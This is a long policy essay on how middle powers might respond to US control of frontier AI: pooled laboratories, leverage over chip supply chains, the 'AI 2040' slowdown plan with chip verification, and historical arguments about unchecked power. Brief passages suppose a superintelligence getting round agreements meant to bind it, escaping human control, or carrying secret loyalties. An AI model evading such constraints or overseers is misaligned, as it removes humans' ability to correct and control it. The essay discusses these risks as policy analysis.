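They would start with little computing power. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the data that Abecassis and colleagues used. China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had a combined 79,000, about 7 per cent of the American total. That is still enough to train a model on the scale of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI roughly estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 79,000 of them could do this in about six months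 if they did nothing else. Had the six countries started in October 2025, they would have finished in April 2026, nine months after xAI released Grok 4.

The blueprint relied on Europe to add chips quickly by building five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with over 100,000 chips. But according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the European Commission didn't open the tender until July 2026, and the first sites will probably start operating around mid-2028.

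According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The list comes from Google Scholar's "machine learning" tag. Because either origin or workplace is enough, a Canadian who has spent 20 years at an American company counts, and so does a researcher from Russia, which is unlikely to join. Citations also reflect published work, whereas much of the skill in building a frontier model is unpublished. A project could try to recruit these 87 people, but many would have to leave very well-paid jobs.

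Abecassis and colleagues proposed an institution with a few core research sites linked to data centres in several countries. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, roughly as member states do at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. Appointed managers would run the work under government supervision.

The group left open whether the institution would license its models or publish them. Publishing would recreate the problem Qin's neighbours had, because countries that paid nothing would get the same model as those that paid billions. Licensing would give governments a reason to join, but make the project less useful to everyone else.

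### What keeping up would cost

The blueprint projected that the cost of a leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These figures cover a single run and a single cluster, and a laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier must also pay for staff, failed experiments and new clusters.

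Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, tried to price the whole effort just after the June ban. He arrived at about $500 billion over four years, while warning that his figures for chips and data centres might be well off:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
| --- | --- |
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
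| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |

The political payments would hold down energy bills and compensate regions that host data centres. Leicht called them "effectively a package of bribes".

Rich countries could afford this. It would cost $125 billion a year, about half a per cent of the European Union's output, or 0.3 per cent of combined output if the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan also paid. But Leicht told Reed (2026) that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost, and that probably no treasury in the world would currently pay its share. The project would have no clear customers, and both voters and Washington might turn against it.

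Washington could also stop the project directly, because it would need American chips and, at first, American AI to help write its software. Leicht's answer was a "coercion shield", in which members would withhold lithography machines, materials and perhaps memory if the United States blocked the chips. Nvidia needs those supplies, so it would lobby for the project inside the United States.

Leicht thought the project might release a frontier model within two years of its launch if all went well, but he concluded that none of this would happen in the real world. The blogger guywj replied in *The Future's Not Set* that Leicht's essay risked becoming a case for doing nothing.

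Leicht rejected the cheaper option of a laboratory that stays several months behind, arguing that if the United States locks its best models away, followers can neither study nor distil them, and if it doesn't, buying them is better value. This leaves out temporary interruptions, such as the 18 days in June 2026 when access was lost. An older model that no foreign government can switch off is a reasonable reserve for such periods. Chinese open-weight models already serve this purpose almost free, however, so the case for paying is strongest for armies and other users that cannot trust the Chinese models.

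### Who pays and who decides

No group of governments is known to have created or funded anything like the institution described in the blueprint. Brookings wrote in September 2026 that countries had not coordinated, and blamed divisions in Europe and worries in Japan and South Korea about trust and technology transfer.

Middle powers' existing AI projects are either small or national. France's supercomputing agency is working with the University of Bristol on ways to train models across borders without moving the data. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is building models for robots and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. South Korea is funding competing domestic groups. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised in April to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, but said this should not be seen as weakening ties with the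 United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Europe has trouble paying even for its own projects. In February 2025, the EU announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The tender 17 months later offered up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU. Member states still compete over where the computers will go and whose company will lead. A new EU tax to repay joint borrowing would need every member's consent.

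Brookings compares two earlier European efforts. Airbus had a balance sheet, customers with binding orders and a company responsible for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, a project to build a European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any single party was responsible for. It never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

Brookings concludes that governments should act as customers. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so committing 1 per cent of that to jointly built AI would bring in €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. Countries would get access in return for their contributions, and a supermajority would settle large spending decisions so that no single member could block them. This plan is more practical than the blueprint, partly because it would start with one project in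 industrial AI instead of a rival to the best American models. It would still cost several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings acknowledges that existing European and national schemes could supply only tens of billions.

A coalition that solved these problems would still have to keep its members. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. Leicht thought Britain was also the country the United States could most easily tempt away with data centres and an exemption from export controls. He expected the EU, Canada and Australia to form the core and doubted that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Without South Korea, the coercion shield would lack most of the memory chips it needs to deter coercion.

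Leicht's remedy was to make members hand over most of their contribution at the start, so that they would lose a lot by leaving. Washington might still object to the coalition. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says that membership in Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft does not name China, so it could apply to a laboratory run by Europe and Japan. Nobody outside the department knows whether it was sent.

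### Bargaining for access

Davidson advised middle powers against building their own frontier models, because he thought they would find it very hard to catch up. In a plan published through Forethought in May 2026, he argued that the United States is not certain to beat China to superintelligence, or in the industrial expansion that might follow, and that it needs allied chips, machines and diplomatic support to do so. He proposed that in return for this help, the allies demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces.

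Some of his methods are friendly. Allies could host data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access, or buy large stakes in the companies once they list on the stock market. They could also buy so much from the companies that cutting them off would ruin the seller, though this would make a cut-off worse for the allies too. Hosting has the clearest benefit, since it gives the companies a reason to argue the allies' case in Washington. But a company's promise of access offers little protection, because the US government can overrule it in 90 minutes, as it did on 12 June.

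The guarantee therefore needs a threat behind it. Davidson thought the only serious threat was to side with China. If the United States refused access and China offered it, the allies would sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States. He acknowledged that this was far outside what governments now consider acceptable.

### Why the threat is hard to believe

An ally's threat to turn to China works only if Washington expects the ally to carry it out, and doing so would hurt the ally badly. Suppose losing American AI would set a country back 5 units a year. Turning to China would recover 3 of those units but sacrifice American protection and trade worth 6, for a total loss of 8. The country would therefore remain a US ally and go without American AI, and Washington would ignore the threat because it knows this.

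If the country had rearmed and found other markets, it would lose only 2 from a break with the United States. Turning to China would then mean losing 4 instead of 5, so the threat would be believable. On these invented numbers, a European government might do more for its access to AI by buying air defences than by training a model.

An ally's threat to defect could sway Washington even if Washington doubted it. If the United States would gain 2 by refusing access but lose 10 if the ally defected, it should grant access once it thinks the chance of defection is above 20 per cent.

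The countries with the most to withhold are in the worst position to threaten to side with China. Taiwan can hardly align with the state that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea rely on American forces. The Netherlands has more freedom, and ASML's machines are irreplaceable for now, but American export rules cover some equipment made abroad with American technology. The Dutch government could stop shipments to American chip plants more easily than it could redirect them to Chinese ones. Delaying deliveries would also harm the Netherlands less than changing sides, so the threat would be more believable.

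China may not be much of an alternative either. Marks notes in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* that Beijing has shown little willingness to give the Gulf states firm security guarantees or take over the American military role there. China could replace the AI models that an ally gets from the United States, but probably not the military protection.

Gideon Rachman objected in The Straits Times that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent. His objection applies to both plans, because the United States could respond outside AI. Leicht told Reed that the United States could impose tariffs on unrelated goods, stop sharing intelligence or reduce its help to Ukraine. Leicht thought no clever AI policy could solve this, and that countries needed more power of other kinds.

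The United States also depends on its allies, which is the best reply to Rachman. Brookings lists lithography, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory among the things American companies buy from Europe, Japan and South Korea. But it opposes using them as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Davidson and Leicht would answer that unused leverage did not protect anyone in June. China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 won a truce within weeks, but China, unlike these allies, does not rely on American troops. A reasonable compromise would be for allies to agree privately on what they would withhold and say little about it until the next ban.

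### Binding a superintelligence

Access might not be enough if the United States pulled so far ahead that it no longer needed its allies. Davidson suggested two ways to make a bargain hold after that point, one of which is to give allies the means to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement after building superintelligence. It is hard to imagine any American government agreeing to this, and a superintelligence would very probably find a way round it.

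The other plan is to build the superintelligence so that it refuses to help the United States or China attack other states or override their sovereignty. The United States could still outgrow every other country economically. Davidson thought Americans might accept this, because they would keep the wealth and security they cared about and give up only conquest. In exchange, other countries would cooperate and leave the data centres alone.

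A binding promise would have to survive every attempt to escape it. A later president might retrain the AI that made it, switch that AI off, build a stronger one or send troops to the data centre. If any of these worked, the promise would hold only as long as the president chose to keep it. If none did, the United States would have permanently handed military and political power to an AI, which Davidson admitted might seem insane to Americans. Other governments would also struggle to check the promise. Besides inspecting the AI's training, they would need to know whether humans and other AI systems together could overpower it.

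Davidson expected any real version to be gradual, with AI systems that respect other states taking over more functions until nobody could easily reverse the change. Allies could start modestly by asking to see the rules that AI systems in the American government must follow, and by arguing that military AI should obey international law. These requests are worth making in any case, but they would not give allies a guarantee, because Washington could rewrite the rules.

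### Which plan needs a slow transition

Pooling resources takes years. If governments need two years to agree and the project needs two more to produce a frontier model, they get nothing useful before the fourth year. At the blueprint's growth rate for training costs of 2.4 times a year, a two-year delay makes a leading training run nearly six times as expensive. If costs grew by 30 per cent a year instead, the same delay would add about 70 per cent, which a finance ministry could plan for.

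Bargaining can start at once because ASML's machines already exist, but the leverage they provide will last only until the United States can build its own. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology in ASML's best machines, took roughly 20 years to develop. If research went ten times as fast as in the twentieth century, the United States might reproduce it in about two years, plus the time to build factories. At twice the twentieth-century pace, it would need about ten years. Both estimates are crude, and a country that knows the machines work could probably go faster.

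Of the two plans, only bargaining has much chance in a fast transition, and it has to succeed quickly. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues likewise think supply-chain chokepoints are most valuable in the scenarios that are most dangerous for middle powers. Slow progress helps both plans, but it helps pooling more, making it difficult rather than nearly impossible.

Extra time helps only governments that notice what is happening. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht used the example of the Biden administration's 2025 rule on chip exports, which sorted countries into three tiers. The rule put India in the middle tier and split the European Union between two, yet Leicht saw no meaningful public reaction, although the European Commission did say it was concerned. The exception was the United Arab Emirates, which had money for chips and energy to run them, and negotiated a deal that helped persuade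 the Trump administration to scrap the rule. A single determined government can evidently bargain successfully. Awareness has grown since then, but middle powers' spending has barely changed. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reported that middle powers were realising in July that access to American technology might be less stable than they had hoped.

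The two plans also depend on the same leverage. Middle powers can threaten to withhold lithography machines to protect their supply of chips for a joint laboratory or of American models, but Washington is less likely to meet both demands than either one. Leicht called his project an all-in bet for this reason. If it produced only a second-best model, its members would have used their leverage to build something the United States did not need. Leicht gave the same warning about AI self-sufficiency in general in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*.

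A slow transition would let middle powers carry out the two plans in order. They could bargain for models and chips while their lithography machines were still irreplaceable, and use the time gained to build an AI laboratory of their own. But a good bargain would remove much of the pressure to build, and governments would have to keep funding a laboratory they would not need until the machines stopped giving them leverage.

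## A deliberately slow transition: AI 2040: Plan A

The United States and China could perhaps choose how fast AI progresses, but middle powers cannot. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal by Kokotajlo and five colleagues, describes a year-by-year scenario in which the two governments agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that team members put the chance of something like it happening at about 5 to 20 per cent.

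In the story, the American president elected in 2028 has four options besides Plan A. Plan D is to race ahead, Plan C uses a few months of the American lead to work on safety, and Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI. Plan S stops the development of new AI. Only Plan A would let other countries catch up while AI keeps improving.

### Four principles

Plan A would slow the transition by banning intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves ever faster. AI would keep improving at roughly its historical pace until the mid-2030s, when it would match the best human experts in nearly every field. It would stay at that level until researchers, with help from these systems, had worked out how to make smarter ones safe. If that took longer than expected, the pause could continue past 2040.

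Research transparency means that companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train AI, including designs and training methods. They would keep the trained models secret, because terrorists could strip the safeguards from a downloaded model.

Broad diffusion means that companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that nobody has a monopoly.

The plan needs reversibility because computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so if the agreement collapsed, a new race would go much faster than the one it had stopped. Each country would need a way to destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing. Chips could stop working unless the rival government kept sending them a code. A cruder method would be for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize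 them without firing missiles at the other's home territory. Kokotajlo would use both methods.

The transition would still feel fast to people living through it. In the scenario, economic growth reaches about 85 per cent a year by 2032 or 2033, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37.

### Checking for cheats

Neither government would trust the other, so they would start by counting chips. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow each new chip to a licensed data centre. Sales records and the power consumption of large data centres would reveal most older chips. The team expects inspectors to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would then go to sites that both countries could audit and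 monitor.

Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would later add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If a crisis came before the equipment was ready, inspectors could touch the chips to check that they were cold, and therefore switched off. That would work immediately, but nobody could use the chips until the equipment was ready.

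The team also imagined China hiding smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. It calculated that a project using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts the timetable of about three years from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement.

Verification would also get harder with time. As chips and algorithms improve, a university might eventually be able to train a dangerous AI on its own computers, and inspectors could not find every such machine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to halt development, has the same weakness. A deliberately slow transition might therefore last a decade or two, but probably not several generations.

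### Slowness and openness

Kokotajlo thinks diffusion would follow from the first two principles. Banning intelligence explosions and publishing research, he said, "will naturally create a situation where other companies and countries catch up". This resembles the prediction that slow progress produces several strong states, but it adds a condition that an ordinary slow transition need not meet. The catch-up has five steps:

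| Step | Cause |
| --- | --- |
| A lead of a few months stays small in terms of capability | Slowness |
| Followers can read how the leader trains its models | Openness |
| Companies gain little by racing to find methods that rivals can copy at once | Openness |
| Followers have time to build data centres and train their own models | Slowness |
| The frontier stops in the mid-2030s and followers reach it | An agreed halt |

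Suppose a follower needs a year to match an American advance by itself, or three months if it can read the recipe. Its gap, in years of progress at the twentieth-century pace, depends on how fast technology is advancing:

| Pace of technology | Secret research | Published research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice the twentieth-century pace | 2 years | 6 months |
| 100 times the twentieth-century pace | 100 years | 25 years |

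If a gap becomes dangerous at 20 years, openness alone would not protect the follower in the fast case, because the follower would still need three months to train a model. A slow transition would protect it even without openness, as long as the delay stayed under ten years. Openness matters more for ending dependence, because without it a slow transition could leave American models much better than the alternatives for years, as in Carnegie's "Tiered Access" world.

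The agreed halt may help followers even more. If the leader stops, a country that is a year behind and improving at the leader's previous pace catches up in a year. In an ordinary slow transition, nothing would make the leader stop, so that country would stay a year behind.

Countries with equally good models would still differ in power, because those with more chips could run more AI experts. Millions of these experts could speed up weapons research enormously even while AI itself had stopped improving. Kokotajlo said the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in computing power, part of which the agreement would lock in. With equally good models and the chips each country had in October 2025, the United States could run nearly five times as many AI workers as China, and about 14 times as many as the other six G7 countries combined.

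In the scenario, governments limit the consequences by restricting computing power and robots so that economies grow by no more than about one doubling a year. Alexander illustrates the danger of having no cap with an example in which the United States grows by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent. The American economy would then grow ninefold relative to China's in a decade. If both doubled every year, their relative sizes would not change. The cap could therefore stop the United States from outgrowing everyone else, but it could also stop poorer countries from closing the gap.

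Kokotajlo thinks full openness is probably the least likely part of the plan. As a fallback, he would accept independent auditors who could inspect the research. Auditors would still let the United States and China check each other, but other countries would learn much less. The team guesses, very roughly, that 67 per cent of progress in algorithms would leak out under full openness, 47 per cent if auditors published edited reports, and 14 per cent if researchers had to stay inside secure sites.

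### What other countries get

| Period | The United States and China | Other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027–28 | AI keeps advancing and becomes the main issue in the American election | No part in the deal yet |
| 2029 | They agree a deal and stop AI development for about six months to set up verification | The two governments consult them |
| Early 2030s | They resume training and raise the permitted level of capability together | Most major countries join what becomes the Consortium, and people everywhere can use the new models |
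| Mid-2030s | They halt AI at the level of top experts | Companies in several countries reach the same level |
| 2040 | AI systems that researchers consider safe develop superintelligence | They share in the benefits |

The benefits include a dividend for Americans, which Alexander describes as starting at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaching the equivalent of $1.6 million by 2035. Foreigners later get a smaller dividend. Kokotajlo called the difference a concession to political reality and would like the payments to become equal in the long run.

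It is much less clear how much say these countries would have. Kokotajlo said that every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain would have to take part, but admitted that the scenario gives little detail on how much power each would get. Alexander describes the others as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and thinks they don't strictly need to take part, because none of them, acting alone, can do much with AI.

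Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over technology, exemptions and security guarantees. The objection is strong because the two governments could not control the supply of chips without Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines.

Hosting data centres could give a country power, since its troops could destroy them. Kokotajlo thinks Mongolia might also get a share in the data centres on its territory. But the host would have to accept that a foreign army might come to seize them. Canadians might find that hard if the army were American, given Trump's talk of annexing their country.

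Plan A would limit American power without a coalition against the United States. Washington would agree to let China shut down new American data centres, in return for the same power over China's. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. Other states would gain capability through this partnership, so they would not have to see the United States as a common threat or combine against it, two steps at which earlier coalitions often failed. Japan, for example, would not have to side with China to get better AI. But countries that had never organised themselves would have little protection if the United States and China changed the terms.

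### Why the leader would agree

Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. He offers Americans three reasons to want one anyway: they might lose control of a superintelligence, a president or company boss might use it to end American democracy, and frightened rivals might start a war. He intends each reason to be enough for people who reject the other two.

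China would also have to believe it was losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, argues that it may not believe this. The American lead in models is only about eight months, and China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The best time for a deal might therefore be when the race is close and neither side is confident of winning.

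Other American proposals would extend the lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends this to buy time and gain leverage over China. IFP, an American think tank that published the same list, also recommends preparing verification measures with Beijing. A government could do both for a while, but it would lose much of that leverage once it published the research.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. American companies spend perhaps half of their computing power on research and training, and he suggested limiting that share to 20 per cent, which might slow their progress by 25 to 50 per cent. Chinese progress would slow too, since much of it depends on copying American work. This would be easier than Plan A, but if the research stayed secret, other countries would get Plan A's slower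 pace without its openness.

### Who settles disputes

In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that can keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators think it is dangerous. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, countries end up banning whatever a "majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe.

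The critique compares this to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Agreements normally limit how their members can settle disputes, but Plan A has no step between arguing and destroying each other's data centres. This gap would be hard to fix, because neither power would want other countries to cast the deciding vote. Kokotajlo replied that the team would welcome a better procedure, and that openness backed by a mutual threat would still be better than the present situation. That may be true for the two powers, but a rule based on clout gives small countries almost no say.

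Davidson pointed out that a government that caught its rival cheating might also decide not to carry out the threat, because it would have to sacrifice much of its own economy. Kokotajlo thinks this sacrifice is useful because it would stop governments from destroying data centres over minor quarrels. But if AI produced half of American output and a third of China's, destroying all the data centres would hurt the United States more, and China might gain from a breakdown.

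### Ideas that nobody can take back

Controls on data centres might not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader thought researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and he wanted to restrict the sharing of such knowledge. Another replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which Plan A controls. The plan would also slow research on algorithms directly. One of its writers was open to stricter rules given enough political support, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe.

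Keeping the new method secret could also mean that only the American and Chinese governments have it, and each might then use it without telling the other. Publishing it would help everyone else, though countries with the most chips would still benefit most.

Davidson suggested the opposite trade-off, in which governments stop building new data centres and let algorithms improve. If the deal then collapsed, countries would not have years of accumulated chips to race with. Kokotajlo considered this reasonable but preferred his own version because data centres, unlike algorithmic advances, can be destroyed. A freeze on construction would also disadvantage middle powers by preserving the enormous American lead in computing power.

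### Joint rule by two powers

The two governments might also keep the benefits for themselves. One commenter on the critique argued that for every plan to spread power, there is an otherwise identical plan in which the people carrying it out keep the power, and that they will always prefer that version. In one of the AI Futures Project's roughly 100 war games, the AI was safe, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. European and other governments tried to stop them, apparently without much success.

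Plan A would help the two governments do this by giving them control over the supply of chips and monitors in the data centres. It also bans new advanced open-weight models, which are among middle powers' best protections against another American cut-off. According to the critique, services that guarantee not to store users' data could use the equivalent of only 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, while services without such a guarantee could use 100 billion. Unless other countries had their own safeguards, Washington and Beijing might be able to read much of what foreign companies and ministries asked their AI.

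Kokotajlo replied that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that a group of governments, including some democracies, would be far better than a single global dictator. He also said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open models and with much more private use. Another participant expected companies in several countries to provide AI, and thought European governments using a European company's service would jointly audit it to check that none of them was spying on the others. Published training records would make it harder for anyone to give an AI secret loyalties, but would offer less protection if both governments agreed to falsify them.

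The 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which Kokotajlo accepts as a partial precedent, shows that rivals can cooperate to keep others weak. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear powers, and the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while the rest gave up the right to acquire them. Under Plan A, countries with chip factories or lithography machines would have the most leverage before they signed. They could demand votes, their own data centres and the right to publish models, which would all protect them better than a promised dividend.

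## Whether several centres of power would be better than one

A counterweight to the United States would be worth building only if a world of several powers were better than a world dominated by one. The main argument for several powers is that a single dominant power might abuse its position. Critics fear that rival powers would go to war, neglect safety in a race to superintelligence or let dangerous weapons spread.

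### Unchecked power

Waltz wrote that "unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others". He argued that even a dominant state that sincerely acts for peace and justice decides what those words mean, and other countries may disagree. He noted that America's founders feared unchecked power at home, and asked why it should be any less dangerous abroad.

Waltz also thought that safety makes a dominant state erratic. While the Soviet Union threatened the United States, allies could count on American protection because protecting them served American security. Without a serious threat, domestic politics shapes American policy. In his account, the United States failed to respond to the killing in Bosnia until Senator Bob Dole moved to make it an issue in the next presidential election.

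Rival states are only partly comparable to branches of government under a constitution. A court can overrule a president peacefully because both accept the same constitution, but one state usually checks another by threatening to hurt it.

Some philosophers think unchecked power is harmful even if its holder never misuses it. They call themselves republicans, after a tradition that runs from ancient Rome to the American founders, and they define freedom as independence from anyone's arbitrary power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave whose kind master seldom interferes. If freedom meant only a lack of interference, this slave would be fairly free, and would become freer by learning to keep the master in a good mood. Republicans think this is absurd, because the master could still start whipping the slave at any time.

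*The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) applies the idea to whole peoples. A benevolent colonial government might protect its subjects well, but it would still dominate them, because nothing would force it to keep protecting them. A free people must also be safe from domination by other states. Pettit's test for a free person is whether they can look others in the eye without fear or deference, and most prime ministers would fail it when meeting the president of the only country with superintelligence.

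Critics of the republican view of freedom have argued since the eighteenth century that talk of dependence on a master is just an obscure way of describing the risk of interference. Defenders of the view answer that this risk can fall either because the master becomes kinder or because he has less power. A middle power can likewise lower the risk of another AI ban by pleasing Washington or by having a good model of its own. Even if both lowered the risk equally, only the second would make the country less dependent on Washington's goodwill.

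Reducing domination is a real benefit, but it isn't the only thing that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people would want to live under rules that controlled every detail of their lives, however fairly they were applied. A country might similarly accept some domination if the alternative were a high risk of war.

### Athens and its allies

In 478 BC, after the Greeks had defeated a Persian invasion, many cities around the Aegean asked Athens to lead an alliance against Persia. Each member of this alliance, now called the Delian League, contributed warships or money. According to the Athenian historian Thucydides, most chose money because their citizens disliked serving far from home. Athens spent the money on its own fleet, and allies that later rebelled had neither the ships nor the experience to win.

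Naxos tried to leave the Delian League, the Athenian-led alliance against Persia, around 470 BC, and Athens besieged it until it gave in. Thasos rebelled in 465 BC after a dispute with Athens over a mine and some trading posts, and lost its fleet, its walls and the mine. Athens took over the league's treasury in 454 BC and kept collecting money from the members after the fighting with Persia had largely stopped.

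In 416 BC, Athens attacked Melos, a small island that had refused to join its alliance. Athens' allies supplied about half of the soldiers. In Thucydides' account, the Athenian envoys told the Melians that justice applies only between equals. The Melians refused to submit, but surrendered after a siege. The Athenians killed the men they captured and enslaved the women and children.

Athens was a democracy, so free institutions at home do not guarantee good behaviour abroad. Its allies chose to pay instead of building ships, much as a middle power might buy American AI instead of developing its own. Paying was convenient each year, but it eventually left the allies unable to resist Athens.

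The story is weaker evidence that several centres of power are better than one than it first appears, because Athens already had a powerful rival in Sparta, which led another alliance. The Melians, whose ancestors were Spartan colonists, held out partly because they hoped for Spartan help, which never came. The Athenians argued that sparing a weak island would make them look weak to their own subjects, and their long struggle with Sparta increased that worry. The rivalry did not protect Melos and may have made Athens more ruthless.

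### Restraint without need

Ikenberry replies to such stories that a dominant state may restrain itself by working through institutions, as he thought the United States had. It has selfish reasons to do so, since leading willing followers takes fewer resources than coercing them, and good institutions may still serve its interests after its power has declined.

Superintelligence would weaken both reasons. A country whose AI could design its weapons, staff its factories and run its armed forces would need few followers, and it might also expect never to decline.

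Waltz doubted that institutions restrained strong states even in ordinary times. The United States had created the Bretton Woods monetary system, which fixed exchange rates after the Second World War, but President Nixon broke with it in 1971 when it no longer suited American interests. Waltz thought NATO had outlasted the Cold War mainly because the United States wanted it to.

Athens tried self-restraint when it founded a second league in the 370s BC, promising its allies that it would not collect tribute, install garrisons or let its citizens own land in their territory. Athens needed allies against Sparta, and they needed this reassurance. After Thebes broke Spartan power in 371, Athens became more aggressive, and several important allies rebelled in 357. They won because Athens was much weaker than it had been a century earlier, but allies of a country with superintelligence could not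 count on it being that weak.

The United States might still show restraint because it would give up little by doing so. A country with superintelligence would not need tribute, and Forethought's plan for middle powers assumes that controlling other nations is not an important American goal. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state achieve its aims against any opponent, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with negligible losses. A state with only a decisive advantage might leave China alone to avoid losing trade or a few cities, but this reason for restraint would disappear as its advantage grew.

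Domestic politics might do more to restrain the United States, since many Americans would object to conquering Canada. But Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. Superintelligence could therefore remove foreign and domestic restraints at about the same time. The United States might still restrain itself, but other countries would be unwise to rely on that.

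### Other reasons to want several powers

Forethought's plan includes a list of further arguments for keeping middle powers strong. Davidson described the list as a brainstorm and admitted that living in Britain biased him.

If the United States dominates the world and its political system fails, the failure is global. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single centre of power tempts attackers and rewards the most ruthless people inside it. Suppose three equal powers each have a 20 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, independently of the others. The chance that all three become tyrannies is 0.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent with a single power. But the chance of at least one tyranny rises to 49 per cent.

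Having several centres of power is therefore safer if a failure stays within one country, but more dangerous if it spreads. Other countries might be able to contain a tyranny, but probably not a superintelligence that had escaped human control. Governments that relied on the same AI models could also all suffer from the same hidden flaw.

Davidson also thought that strong middle powers could help keep the United States democratic. They would want this because a democracy would be more likely to stay loyal to them, and they would also want several American companies to compete for their business. Anyone planning a coup in Washington would have to consider whether the Netherlands would keep supplying chip-making machines. But governments often deal with whoever holds power, especially when they need something. Foreign pressure might matter most in the first days of a coup, while American officials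 and soldiers were still deciding whom to obey.

Several centres of power would also let countries try different political systems and learn which ones work well with advanced AI. A single authority might settle on one system too early and make its values permanent. However, competition between states doesn't necessarily reward good government. Rendall and colleagues note that actors that don't give priority to gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do. A country that put its citizens' welfare first might therefore fall behind neighbours that spent more on weapons. Experiments would be more useful if states were secure enough to govern themselves differently and people could move between them.

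Finally, Davidson thought that bargaining between several powers would favour shared norms. A government that wants others to accept its plan for dividing up outer space, for example, has to give reasons they might share, so agreements tend to reflect the bargainers' better values. The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 shows the weakness of this argument. The colonial powers agreed rules for claiming territory in Africa and promised to protect its people and help end slavery, but no African government took part. King Leopold II of Belgium then ran the Congo as a private colony, under a system of forced labour in which millions of people may have died. Bargaining helps the parties that take part in it, so middle powers have good reason to want to be included.

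### A Chinese-led bloc

China is the only country that could soon lead a strong counterweight to the United States. Whether its bloc would protect smaller countries depends largely on whether they could change sides. During the Cold War, Yugoslavia broke with Stalin in 1948 and survived with Western aid. Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, but Soviet troops crushed the attempt and the West did not intervene. The United States helped to overthrow elected governments in its own sphere, including Guatemala's in 1954. The two superpowers often limited each other where they competed, but faced little restraint elsewhere.

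Something similar happened in Greece after Athens fell. Sparta had promised to free the Greeks, and its commander Lysander did return the surviving Melians to their island. But he also installed garrisons and small ruling groups of Sparta's supporters in many of the cities he had freed.

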